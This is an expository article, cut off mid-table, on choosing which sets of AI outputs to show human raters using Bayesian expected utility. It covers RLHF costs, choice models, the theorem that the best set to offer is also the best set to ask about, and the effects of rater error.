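# Choosing Sets of AI Outputs to Show Human Raters by Expected Utility

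## Asking people which AI output is best

Bayesian preference elicitation is a method for finding out what a person wants by asking a few carefully chosen questions. The questioner starts with a probability distribution over what the person might want, asks the question whose answer should most improve a later decision, and updates the distribution using the answer. An early application was advice on prenatal tests, and later ones included recommender systems for cars, cameras and films. The method also suits AI systems that learn from human judgement. Such a system can show a person several candidate outputs (texts, images, robot trajectories), ask which is best, and use the answer to decide what to produce next, but it must first choose which outputs to show together.

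### How judgements train a model

Most work on learning from human judgement now concerns language models, and the usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as a pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example outputs that people wrote. The model then generates two or more outputs for the same prompt, and a rater, the person who judges them, says which is better. From many such picks the developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. They adjust its parameters until the outputs that raters picked tend to score above the ones they passed over. In the last step they tune the policy, which is the language model regarded as a rule for producing outputs, to maximise

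average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without that penalty, the policy can drift towards outputs that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and tune the policy on the picks directly.

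Developers ask for comparisons because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write a good one. Comparing can also be quicker than scoring. In a small survey on paintings, *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) recorded 10.7 seconds per item for comparisons and 27.3 seconds for ratings. Raters nearly always compare just two outputs. *QUIVER* (2026), a method for choosing between kinds of preference question, describes current RLHF pipelines as relying almost exclusively on pairs. This is largely because of habit and software. The standard formula for fitting a reward model takes one chosen and one rejected output, so developers reduce richer judgements to that form. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law" and points to image generators, where picking one from many is the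 default. Some developers use larger sets for text too. Raters for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, according to the course notes *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025). OpenAI's contractors compare four ChatGPT answers and mark each from 1 to 7, according to Clubic's *Oui, il y a vraiment des humains chez OpenAI*, which draws on reporting by the news site 404 Media.

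Human judgements are expensive. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one human preference pair costs about $1.30, based on crowdworker costs in an earlier project. In the same paper, a pair that one AI model generates and another judges costs one to two cents. The time needed varies with the material. Raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute per judgement, but those in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took about seven minutes (419 seconds) to rank two long answers to deliberately hard questions. Specialists cost more. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports an average rate of $111 an hour at Mercor, a company that supplies doctors, lawyers and engineers to AI laboratories. At that rate, a seven-minute comparison costs about $13. The article also reports that Mercor's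 chief executive, who has an interest in the estimate, puts demand at three to four times supply.

One response is to replace human raters with synthetic data, which the results of Banerjee and colleagues partly support. At every budget where they trained models on both kinds of data, synthetic pairs matched or beat human ones. But the gains from synthetic data levelled off within a few hundred dollars, while models trained on the better human data kept improving. On helpfulness, the human data overtook the synthetic peak for two of three base models once the human budget reached $13,000, but on summarisation it never caught up. The case for human raters therefore depends heavily on how much a model learns from each judgement.

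Choosing the questions is one way to raise that amount. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Their raters were simulated and saw only pairs, and part of the reduction came from updating the policy as answers arrived. Still, a tenfold reduction is large enough to make the selection of outputs worth studying, and the same principle can apply to sets of more than two.

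### Utility, belief and one answer

A utility function u(x; w) measures how much a rater values output x, and the parameters w capture how raters differ. In a simple linear version, w is a list of weights, perhaps one for accuracy and one for brevity, and u is the weighted sum of the output's scores on those features. Reward models often have the same form with many more features. The features come from a language model, and the weights are learned in training. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Liu and colleagues list provides 4,096 features.

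The system does not know w. Its belief P(w) is a probability distribution over the values w might take. Ordinary reward-model training keeps only the single value that fits the data best, and this discards information that a questioner needs: a question is worth asking when values of w that are still plausible favour different outputs. Under a given belief, the expected utility of an output is its average utility over those values,

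EU(x) = Σ_w P(w) u(x; w),

with an integral in place of the sum when w is continuous. If the system must recommend one output now, it recommends the one with the highest expected utility.

A set query shows the rater a set S of k outputs, drawn from a larger pool of candidates, and asks which one the rater likes best. With k = 2 it is the familiar pairwise comparison. When the rater picks x, the system revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

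P(w | x picked from S) = P(x | S, w) P(w) / Σ_w′ P(x | S, w′) P(w′).

The choice model P(x | S, w) is the assumed probability that a rater with parameters w picks output x from the set S. Observing a pick raises the probability of the values of w that made it likely and lowers the probability of the others.

Suppose there are two types of rater and two candidate answers to a medical question, one short and one long. Based on past experience, the system assigns a probability of 0.6 that a rater is the type that prefers brevity.

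| Rater type | Belief before | Utility of short output | Utility of long output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers brevity | 0.6 | 10 | 4 |
| Prefers detail | 0.4 | 2 | 8 |

Before the system asks the rater anything, the short output has expected utility 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and the long one 5.6, so the system would recommend the short one. It then shows the rater both outputs, assuming that either type of rater picks their favourite 80% of the time. The rater picks the long output, which raises the probability that they prefer detail from 0.4 to (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73. The expected utilities become roughly 4.2 for the short output and 6.9 for the long one, so the system now recommends the long one, although it is still uncertain which type the rater is.

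### Three models of how a rater picks

The 80% in that example was a modelling decision. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) work mainly with three choice models in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, and much of what follows depends on which one applies.

Under the noiseless model the rater always picks the output with the highest utility:

P(x | S, w) = 1 if u(x; w) is the largest utility in S, and 0 otherwise (leaving ties aside).

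Each answer then gives k − 1 inequalities that are treated as certain, because the chosen output must be at least as good as every other output in the set. But a single misclick causes a permanent error. In the example, choosing the long output would set the probability of "prefers brevity" to zero, and no later answer could raise it.

The constant-error model allows for slips at a fixed rate. The rater picks each non-best output with the same small probability β, and the best one otherwise:

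P(x | S, w) is 1 − (k − 1)β for the best output and β for each of the others, where β < 1/k.

The example used β = 0.2 with k = 2. Under this model, a rater picks the worse of two outputs just as often when one is excellent and the other terrible as when they are nearly equal, which is implausible for real people.

The logistic model ties the error rate to the size of the difference:

P(x | S, w) = exp(γ u(x; w)) / Σ_{y in S} exp(γ u(y; w)).

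The number γ sets how consistent the rater is. At γ = 0 the picks are random, and as γ grows the model approaches the noiseless one. When two outputs differ in utility by 1/γ, the rater picks the worse one about 27% of the time, and when they differ by 5/γ, this happens less than 1% of the time. For pairs this is the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF developers already use to fit reward models. Plackett–Luce extends it to full rankings. Doubling every utility while halving γ leaves all the pick probabilities unchanged, so we can't tell from picks alone whether a rater has strong preferences or has milder preferences and chooses more consistently.

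The logistic model also implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the odds between two outputs stay the same whatever else is in the set. For any two sets S and T that both contain x and y,

P(x | S, w) / P(y | S, w) = P(x | T, w) / P(y | T, w).

Under the logistic formula, both sides equal exp(γ[u(x; w) − u(y; w)]), which doesn't depend on the other outputs. Developers can therefore fit utilities on pairs and then predict picks from sets of four or ten. The constant-error model violates IIA. If β = 0.1 and x is better than y, the odds of picking x over y from the pair are 0.9 to 0.1, or nine to one. When a third output better than both is added, x and y each have probability 0.1, so the odds become even. The noiseless model satisfies IIA only formally, because the usual statement of the condition exempts probabilities of 0 and 1. Viappiani and Boutilier call IIA one of the more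 controversial axioms in choice theory, and it is especially questionable when a set contains near-copies of an output.

### What the rater model takes for granted

A rater model is well-specified when some value of its parameters gives the true probabilities of raters' choices. For the models above, that amounts to three separate claims:

1. A stable utility function exists inside the model.
2. Picks depend on utilities only through the assumed choice model.
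3. All pooled answers come from the same parameters.

The claim that raters have a stable utility function can fail because the model is too narrow, for example when a rater cares about humour and no feature measures it, or because no stable function exists. Lambert thinks the second is true of much preference data, because preferences drift during and after labelling, vary with framing, and can be cyclic at high complexity. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some evidence on drift. Ten raters repeated their earlier comparisons after three days and favoured the same output in 68% of 75 cases. A rater with fixed utilities who picks the better output 80% of the time would also agree with themselves in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Consistency was also low where the original preference had been slight, as the logistic model would predict. The result therefore rules out the noiseless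 model for these raters but doesn't settle whether a stable utility function exists.

The choice model assumes that no other factor, such as screen position, fatigue or the rater's earlier answers, influences the pick. This assumption lets the system multiply probabilities across questions. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) explicitly assume that each answer is independent of the rest, given the rater's utility function. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that people often construct their preferences while deciding, and describe the utility framework as a "methodological convenience".

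A system that questions one person needs only that person's w, but reward models usually combine answers from many raters, who may disagree. *Human or Synthetic?* reports that two of its researchers, labelling the same 50 comparisons for each task, agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs and 60% of the summaries. More answers will average out the disagreement if it is noise around shared tastes, but if the two people want different things, more answers will only produce a more precise estimate of a compromise that may suit neither of them. The pooled model could therefore be wrong even if every rater had stable utilities and picked by the logistic formula.

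### Where the idea came from

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, treated a patient's utility function as a random variable whose starting distribution could come from databases of earlier patients. Their system asked the question with the highest value of information, meaning the expected improvement in the decision from hearing the answer, and stopped once the expected loss from acting at once fell below a threshold. This rule is myopic because it values each question as if it were the last. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, pointed out that if no single answer could change the decision, the rule gives every question zero value, even where two answers together would change it. Planning whole sequences of questions avoids this problem but is computationally so hard that most later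 work stayed myopic. Price and Messinger (2005) studied recommendation and looked for the set from which a user's best pick would have the highest expected value. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, connected the two problems by proving that, under broad conditions, the best set to recommend is also the best set to ask about. Their 2020 paper pairs that result with a parallel one for minimax regret, a criterion that needs no probabilities and minimizes the worst-case loss over all utility functions still possible.

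## Why the best set to offer is also the best set to ask about

When a chatbot shows a user two candidate answers, the user keeps the better one and the system learns about the user's tastes from the choice. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that these two purposes don't conflict over a single question. If raters choose without error, a set of k outputs that is best to offer is also a best set of k outputs to ask about. The system therefore doesn't have to offer less useful answers in order to ask a better question. The proof is short, but it needs exact definitions of what a set is worth for each purpose.

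### Three ways to value a set

Let P(x | S) be the probability, under the system's current belief, that the rater picks x from the set S. It is the choice model averaged over the possible values of w:

P(x | S) = Σ_w P(x | S, w) P(w).

Let EU(y | x, S) be the expected utility of an output y after the system has seen the rater pick x from S and has revised its belief by Bayes' rule. The expected utility of selection (EUS) is then

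EUS(S) = Σ_{x in S} P(x | S) EU(x | x, S).

This is the average utility of whichever output the rater picks. The expected posterior utility (EPU) is

EPU(S) = Σ_{x in S} P(x | S) max_y EU(y | x, S),

where y ranges over the whole pool. The two formulas differ in one term. In EUS the rater picks x and keeps it. In EPU the rater picks x, the system works out what that implies about the rater's tastes, and it then recommends the best output in the pool, which may be one the rater has never seen.

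The expected value of information (EVOI) is the improvement over recommending something without asking:

EVOI(S) = EPU(S) − max_y EU(y).

The subtracted term is the same for every set, so the set with the highest EPU also has the highest EVOI.

In the earlier example of a short and a long medical answer, the rater picks the long one with probability 0.44, after which the best recommendation is worth about 6.9, and the short one with probability 0.56, after which it is worth about 8.9. The EPU is therefore 0.44 × 6.9 + 0.56 × 8.9, or about 8.0. The system could get 6.8 without asking, so the question has an EVOI of 1.2. The EUS is also 8.0, because the pool contains only these two outputs and the best recommendation after either pick is the output the rater picked.

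EVOI is never negative, because the system can always keep its original recommendation, whose expected utility, averaged over the possible answers, is the same as before. EVOI is zero when that recommendation would still be optimal after every possible answer. The answer may still teach the system about the rater, but it can't yet improve the recommendation.

For a rater who chooses without error, EUS has a simpler form:

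EUS(S) = Σ_w P(w) max_{x in S} u(x; w).

This version is the average, over possible raters, of the utility of each rater's favourite output in the set. Calculating it requires no belief updates.

### Four answers that trade brevity against detail

Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate the difference with four laptops that trade battery life against processor speed. The same numbers can serve as brevity and detail scores for four answers to a question. Suppose a rater is equally likely to care only about detail or only about brevity, so that the rater's utility for an answer is its score on that feature.

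| Output | Brevity | Detail | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| x3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| x4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

A system that had to recommend one answer would choose x2 or x3, the two compromises. It might seem natural to show both of them if the system can show two. But the EUS of the six possible pairs, for raters who choose without error, gives a different ranking:

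| Set | Utility to a rater who wants detail | Utility to a rater who wants brevity | EUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x1, x4} | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| {x1, x3} | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| {x2, x4} | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| {x1, x2} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| {x3, x4} | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| {x2, x3} | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The best pair consists of the two answers with the lowest expected utility, while the two with the highest make the worst pair. A compromise answer is useful when the system has to commit to one answer without knowing who will read it. When the system offers a set, the rater settles that uncertainty by choosing, so it is better to include a favourite for each type of rater. If raters picked at random, EUS would be the average of the outputs' expected utilities, and showing the top-scoring outputs would maximise it, so anyone who selects the two highest-scoring outputs for comparison is in effect assuming that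 the rater's choice carries no information.

All six pairs are equally good questions. Even {x2, x3} separates the types, because a rater who wants detail prefers x2 (0.6 against 0.5) and a rater who wants brevity prefers x3. Once the type is known, the system can recommend whichever of x1 and x4 is worth 1 to that rater. Every pair therefore has an EPU of 1.0 and an EVOI of 1.0 − 0.55 = 0.45. The theorem guarantees that {x1, x4}, the best pair to offer, is among the best questions. The converse is false, because {x2, x3} is also a best question but is the worst pair to offer.

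With only two types, a rater's choice from any pair that separates them reveals the rater's type. Viappiani and Boutilier therefore add a third, "balanced" type, who puts a weight of 0.52 on the first feature (here, brevity) and 0.48 on the second. These raters are nearly indifferent among the four answers, which are worth 0.506, 0.548, 0.552 and 0.544 to them. If all three types are equally likely, x3 is the best single recommendation, with an expected utility of 0.551, and the pairs compare as follows.

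| Set | EUS | EPU | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x1, x4} | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.297 |
| {x1, x3} | 0.717 | 0.848 | 0.297 |
| {x2, x4} | 0.716 | 0.835 | 0.285 |
| {x3, x4} | 0.684 | 0.835 | 0.285 |
| {x1, x2} | 0.683 | 0.848 | 0.297 |
| {x2, x3} | 0.584 | 0.848 | 0.297 |

(The published table has 0.841 and 0.828 where this one has 0.848 and 0.835. The figures here follow from the stated item values, and the correction does not affect which pairs are best.)

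The pairs now differ as questions too, because a single pick from two outputs can't separate three types. A pair's value as a question depends on which types make the same pick. When raters pick from {x2, x3}, the balanced type makes the same pick as those who want brevity. The system then recommends x4 to both, and balanced raters get 0.544, slightly less than the 0.552 they would get from their favourite. When raters pick from {x2, x4}, the balanced type makes the same pick as those who want detail. The system then recommends x1 to both, and balanced raters get only 0.506. Again {x1, x4} is the best set to offer and one of the best questions, and its EUS and EPU are equal. The best set of three, {x1, x3, x4}, contains every type's favourite, but its EPU is only 0.851 because balanced raters gain so little from getting theirs.

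### The proof

The theorem concerns one question followed by one recommendation. It holds for any utility function and any belief, as long as the rater chooses without error. Let S = {s1, …, sk} be any set of k outputs.

*Step 1: EUS(S) is never greater than EPU(S).* After the rater picks an output, the system can always recommend that same output. The best recommendation in the pool is at least as good, so each term in the sum for EPU is at least as large as the matching term in the sum for EUS. This step assumes only that the system can recommend anything it shows, so it holds even when the rater makes errors.

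*Step 2: replace each output with the recommendation that would follow it.* For each si in S, let ti be the output in the pool with the highest expected utility after the rater picks si. Viappiani and Boutilier call this replacement the operator T:

T(S) = {t1, …, tk}.

In the example with two types, T turns {x2, x3} into {x1, x4}, because the system recommends x1 if the rater picks x2 and x4 if the rater picks x3. This requires the reverse of the assumption in step 1, namely that the system is free to show raters anything it could recommend.

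*Step 3: the EUS of the new set is at least the EPU of the old one.* By Bayes' rule, P(si | S) multiplied by the revised probability of w equals P(si | S, w) P(w). Substituting this into the definition of EPU gives

EPU(S) = Σ_w P(w) Σ_i P(si | S, w) u(ti; w).

For any fixed w, the inner sum is a weighted average of the utilities of t1, …, tk, with weights that add up to 1. A weighted average can't exceed the largest of the values averaged. But the largest value is exactly what a rater with parameters w gets when choosing from T(S) without error. Therefore

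EUS(T(S)) = Σ_w P(w) max_i u(ti; w) ≥ EPU(S).

Asking about S and then making a recommendation amounts to assigning each rater one member of T(S) based on indirect evidence. Raters do at least as well if they choose from T(S) themselves. Only this step requires raters to choose without error, and only when they pick from T(S). Mistakes in picking from S would change the weights, but the weights would still add up to 1.

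*Step 4: suppose the theorem is false.* Let S\* be a set of size k with the highest EUS, and suppose that some other set S of size k is a better question, so that EPU(S) > EPU(S\*). Steps 3 and 1 then give

EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S) > EPU(S\*) ≥ EUS(S\*).

So T(S) has a higher EUS than S\*, which contradicts the choice of S\*. Therefore, no set of size k is a better question than S\*.

T(S) can contain fewer than k outputs, because two different picks may lead to the same recommendation or because nobody would pick one of the outputs. With the three rater types, for instance, T turns {x1, x2, x3} into {x1, x4}. If raters choose without error, the system can fill the set back up to k, since adding an output can't lower the utility of a rater's favourite, and the contradiction still holds. If raters sometimes pick the wrong output, an extra option can do harm. That is why the constant-error version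 of the theorem is stated for sets of at most k outputs, while the logistic version holds only approximately.

The same inequalities show that the two values are equal for the best set. Since S\* has the highest EUS, EUS(S\*) ≥ EUS(T(S\*)) ≥ EPU(S\*) ≥ EUS(S\*). This chain starts and ends with the same value, so all its terms are equal. So once the rater picks an answer from S\*, nothing else in the pool has a higher expected utility given that pick, and a system that shows the best set can let the user keep the answer they picked.

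For every question made of artificial outputs, there is a question made of real ones with at least as much value. This includes questions whose answers a designer writes only to test a rater's tastes, such as one absurdly long answer and one of a single word. Step 3 applies even if S contains outputs that the system could never recommend, because T replaces them all with outputs from the pool. Viappiani and Boutilier consider this important in practice, since behavioural researchers often criticise questions about hypothetical products.

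The result has since reappeared in work on preferential Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best design, such as an animation or a walking pattern for an exoskeleton, by asking people to compare candidates. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) proved it for pairs, calling EUS the "expected utility of the best option". In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) extended that version to sets of any size and to general distributions over utility functions, using essentially the same argument by contradiction. They were interested partly because EUS takes less computation than EPU, which requires searching the pool for a new best recommendation after each possible answer. This saving in computation remains even when the raters are paid annotators who have no use for the output they pick. Viappiani and Boutilier also use T directly,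 to improve a set step by step.

### One question at a time

Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, summarised the result as "no exploration/exploitation tradeoff". Exploitation means using what the system already knows to give the user something good now, and exploration means giving up some of that benefit to learn more. If the best set to offer is also the best to ask about, the system needs no separate questioning phase, which is useful because a user can leave a conversation at any moment. But the paper calls the best set "(myopically) maximally informative", and the word "myopically" matters because EPU assumes that the system makes its recommendation straight after the answer.

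Boutilier had already formulated the problem without this restriction. His model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard description of an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing the true state of the world. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays fixed. At each point the system either stops and recommends an output or asks a question q at a cost c(q). The value of holding a belief P is then

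V(P) = max { max_y EU(y), max_q [ −c(q) + δ Σ_r P(r | q) V(P_r) ] },

where r stands for a possible answer to q, P_r is the belief after that answer, and δ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for slightly less. V appears on both sides because, after each answer, the system faces the same decision again with a new belief. The myopic rule replaces V(P_r) with the value of the best recommendation available at that point.

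Boutilier's example of how this can fail has seven decisions. Six outcomes form a ring, and the user likes two neighbouring ones, but the system does not know which two. Six of the decisions are specialised, and each leads to either of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. On average, a specialised decision is worth 0.95 to a user who likes both outcomes, 0.5 to one who likes only one, and 0.05 to one who likes neither. The seventh decision is safe and worth 0.75 on average to every user.

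The system can ask only about the value of one outcome at a time. Suppose it learns that the user likes one outcome. Two neighbouring pairs are still possible, and a specialised decision that suits one of them has an expected utility of about (0.95 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.725. That is below the safe decision's 0.75, so the system keeps recommending the safe decision. No other single answer changes the recommendation either. Every question therefore has an EVOI of zero, and a myopic system recommends the safe decision without asking anything. Yet two or three accurate answers would identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95, which clearly justifies Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question.

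Set queries avoid this problem if raters choose without error. Suppose some output y might be better for the rater than the current recommendation. If the system shows the two together, the rater will pick y whenever it is better, so the EUS of the pair is higher than the expected utility of the current recommendation alone. By step 1 of the proof, the pair's EPU is higher too. EVOI is therefore positive as long as any output in the pool might be an improvement. If users in Boutilier's example could compare the decisions themselves, showing the safe decision next to a specialised one would have an EPU of (0.95 + 5 × 0.75) / 6 = 0.783, which is 0.033 better than not asking.

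This guarantee doesn't extend to other kinds of questions. The recommender in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* (2025) uses EVOI to choose between set queries and attribute queries, which show one item and ask whether the user would like more or less of some quality. It may stop asking when the best EVOI is not positive. That rule is safe for error-free set queries, but a system that could ask only about attributes might stop too early. Similarly, the equivalence theorem covers only queries about items without attributes, as *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) notes.

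Choosing the best set query each time can be a poor plan, even when every query has a positive value. We can see this in Boutilier's example by treating his decisions as seven answers that a chatbot could give: a safe answer and six specialised ones, A1 to A6, arranged in a ring. There are six equally likely types of rater. Each type values one specialised answer at 0.95, its two neighbours at 0.5 and the other three at 0.05. The best pair to offer, and hence the best single question, is the safe answer with any one of the specialised answers. If the rater picks the safe answer, the system has ruled out one type, and the best next question pairs the safe answer with another specialised one, so the system tests one type at a time.

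A system that planned ahead could begin with A1 and A4, which lie on opposite sides of the ring. Raters whose favourite is A6, A1 or A2 pick A1, and the other three types pick A4. After either pick, the safe answer is still the best recommendation, so the question has an EVOI of zero. But it halves the number of possible types, and at most two more questions will identify the rater's favourite. For instance, if the rater picked A1, the system can show A1 with the safe answer and then, if necessary, A2 with A6.

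| Questions asked | Expected utility of the recommendation, myopic choice | Expected utility of the recommendation, planned choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.783 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.817 | 0.817 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The myopic system needs up to five questions to reach 0.95. The theorem still holds at every step, since each question the system asks is the best one if no more will follow. Over three questions, however, exploration again trades off against exploitation. The pair {A1, A4} has an EUS of only 0.65, so a user who sees it and leaves with the answer they picked is worse off, on average, than one who received the safe answer.

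### How much planning would help

Boutilier's results show why most later work stayed myopic. In a problem with just four outcomes and six decisions, the main stage of computing an approximate value function took about 3.3 hours on a 2002 desktop computer. Choosing a question afterwards took only hundredths of a second, but the approximation was so rough that the system frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Computers are much faster now, but the number of possible sequences grows so quickly with the size of the pool and the number of questions that exact planning is still impractical for most applications.

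Myopic choice also has no general guarantee of coming close to the best plan. Such guarantees usually depend on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which asking one question never makes another more valuable. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves that value of information lacks this property. Boutilier's example shows why, because each question in it is worthless alone but valuable after another.

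Myopic choice does eventually find the best output under some technical conditions. Astudillo and colleagues studied a system that repeatedly shows the pair with the highest error-free EUS. They proved that, for a finite pool and under these conditions, the expected gap between the best output and the recommended one shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions. The conditions can hold even when raters make errors. However, the proof does not show how many questions are wasted along the way, which is the main concern when each judgement costs a dollar or more.

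Recent experiments suggest when the loss is likely to be small. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) tested five ways of choosing questions about a user's criteria, with 15 criteria per task and five questions. The results differed by at most 0.04. The paper argues that planning would add little here because its belief model already captures correlations between criteria, so an answer about one criterion also informs the system about others. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because all five methods were myopic and none was compared with a planner. The paper predicts that the gap will widen when questions are scarcer, a few criteria matter much more than the rest, or the belief model is weaker.

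*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) looked ahead directly in the game of Twenty Questions. It chose the opening question by how much that question was expected to narrow down the possibilities after one, two or three questions, then had GPT-5 continue the game. Looking further ahead ruled out fewer possibilities at first but more later, as with A1 and A4. The benefit seemed to come mostly from the early questions, because the different horizons tended to favour the same questions later in the game. These results were estimates from a limited number of simulated games, and the goal was to identify an object, not to recommend one.

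Approximate planners look further ahead than one-step choice without computing a full solution. *Preference Construction* (2025) selects pairwise comparisons with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. It replans after each answer, so it doesn't need to compute a policy for every possible belief. Its reward is the reduction in uncertainty about the person's preferences, whereas EPU counts only information that improves the recommendation. That difference would help in Boutilier's example, because a question that halves the number of possible types earns a reward immediately, even though the recommendation hasn't changed yet.

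## What changes when raters choose with error

Raters misclick, skim and get tired, so a system can't count on them to pick their favourite every time. Suppose that these errors are random, rather than all leaning the same way, and that the system's choice model gives their probabilities correctly. If raters err at a constant rate, the best set to offer is still the best set to ask about, though the theorem needs one small change. If they err more often when outputs are close in value, as the logistic model assumes, this is only approximately true.

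### Errors at a constant rate

Only step 3 of the proof needs error-free raters. It shows that such raters do at least as well picking from T(S) as they do answering S and taking the resulting recommendation. Here T(S) is the set of recommendations that would follow each possible answer to S.

Under the constant-error model, a rater asked about S gives each possible answer with probability at least β, and so receives each member of T(S) with probability at least β. The best outcome for the rater under that constraint is to receive their favourite member as often as possible and each of the others with probability β. A rater who picks directly from T(S) gets exactly this outcome. The inequality EUS(T(S)) ≥ EPU(S) therefore still holds, and Viappiani and Boutilier use it to prove that the best set of at most k outputs to offer is also the best set of at most k outputs to ask about.

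The words "at most" matter because adding an output can now lower a set's expected utility. Suppose half the raters value output A at 10 and output B at 0, the other half value A at 0 and B at 10, and all of them value a third output, Z, at 0. With β = 0.1, the sets compare as follows.

| Set | Chance that the rater picks their favourite | EUS | EPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| {A, B, Z} | 0.8 | 8 | 8.5 |

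The pair is better for both purposes. Raters who pick Z by mistake and keep it get nothing. The system learns nothing about the rater from an answer of Z, but it can still recommend A or B, which are worth 5 on average. If the system had to show exactly three outputs, the EUS and EPU of its best set would differ, and the theorem that they are equal would fail. In the proof, T turns {A, B, Z} into {A, B}, and adding a third output to restore the set's size lowers utility. Requiring exactly two outputs hardly matters, because T shrinks a pair to a single output only when the answer can't change the recommendation.

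### Errors that depend on the gap

Step 3 fails because logistic raters make most of their mistakes between outputs of similar value. They answer fairly reliably when a question compares two very different outputs. The outputs the system would recommend after each answer may be much closer in value, so a rater choosing directly between them would often pick the wrong one. The system's choice, based on the rater's answer to the original question, can then be better than the rater's direct choice.

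To limit the damage, Viappiani and Boutilier work out how much a rater can lose through errors. Consider a pair of outputs whose utilities differ by z. The rater picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(γz)), so the expected loss is

δ(z) = z / (1 + exp(γz)).

When the gap is small, mistakes are common but cheap. When it is large, they are expensive but rare. The worst case lies in between, where the derivative of δ is zero:

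1 + exp(γz) = γz exp(γz), which rearranges to (γz − 1) exp(γz − 1) = 1/e.

The Lambert W function, written L here, solves equations of this form: L(y) is the number for which L(y) exp(L(y)) = y. So γz − 1 = L(1/e), or about 0.2785, and the worst gap is about 1.28/γ. A rater who faces that gap errs 22% of the time. The first equation also implies that exp(−γz) = γz − 1, and substituting this into δ gives the largest possible loss:

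δ = (γz − 1)/γ = (1/γ) L(1/e) ≈ 0.2785/γ.

With more outputs, the worst case is one favourite and k − 1 others that are all equally far below it. The largest loss is then

Δ_k = (1/γ) L((k − 1)/e),

which is 0.463/γ for three outputs. Since units of utility mean little by themselves, it helps to ask how well a rater could detect a difference of that size between two outputs.

| Outputs in the set | Largest expected loss | How often a rater comparing two outputs that far apart picks the worse one |
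|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28/γ | 43% |
| 3 | 0.46/γ | 39% |
| 4 | 0.60/γ | 35% |
| 10 | 1.10/γ | 25% |
| 55 | 2.20/γ | 10% |

For pairs, then, errors cost a rater at most a difference that the same rater would get wrong 43% of the time.

This limit carries over to the equivalence theorem. Error-free raters would do at least as well picking from T(S) as they would with the recommendations that follow a noisy answer to S, and logistic raters do at most Δ_k worse than error-free ones. If S\* is the best set of at most k outputs to offer, it follows that

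EUS(S\*) ≥ EPU of the best question − Δ_k.

The EPU of S\* is at least as high as its EUS, so asking about S\* loses at most Δ_k compared with asking the best question.

Actual losses are usually smaller, because the worst case requires every plausible rater to see the same difference in utility between the options, at the size that makes the loss largest. Viappiani and Boutilier calculated the loss for every pair in a database of 187 student rentals. At γ = 10, the average loss was 0.0087 and the largest was 0.0238, against a bound of 0.0278. The average loss was 12% of the bound at γ = 30 but 61% at γ = 1, so the bound is tightest for the noisiest raters.

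### When the best question is a poor offer

A loss can be small in units of utility but large relative to a question's value. One of the paper's examples has five new outputs, which we can again score for brevity and detail. The rater puts a weight of w on brevity and 1 − w on detail, and every w between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

| Output | Brevity | Detail | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
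| x1 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.515 |
| x2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| x4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Without asking anything, the system would recommend x2, for an expected utility of 0.55. Three of the ten possible pairs show what errors do.

| Set | EUS, no errors | EPU, no errors | EUS, γ = 10 | EPU, γ = 10 | EUS, γ = 1 | EPU, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x1, x2} | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.647 | 0.653 | 0.555 | 0.555 |
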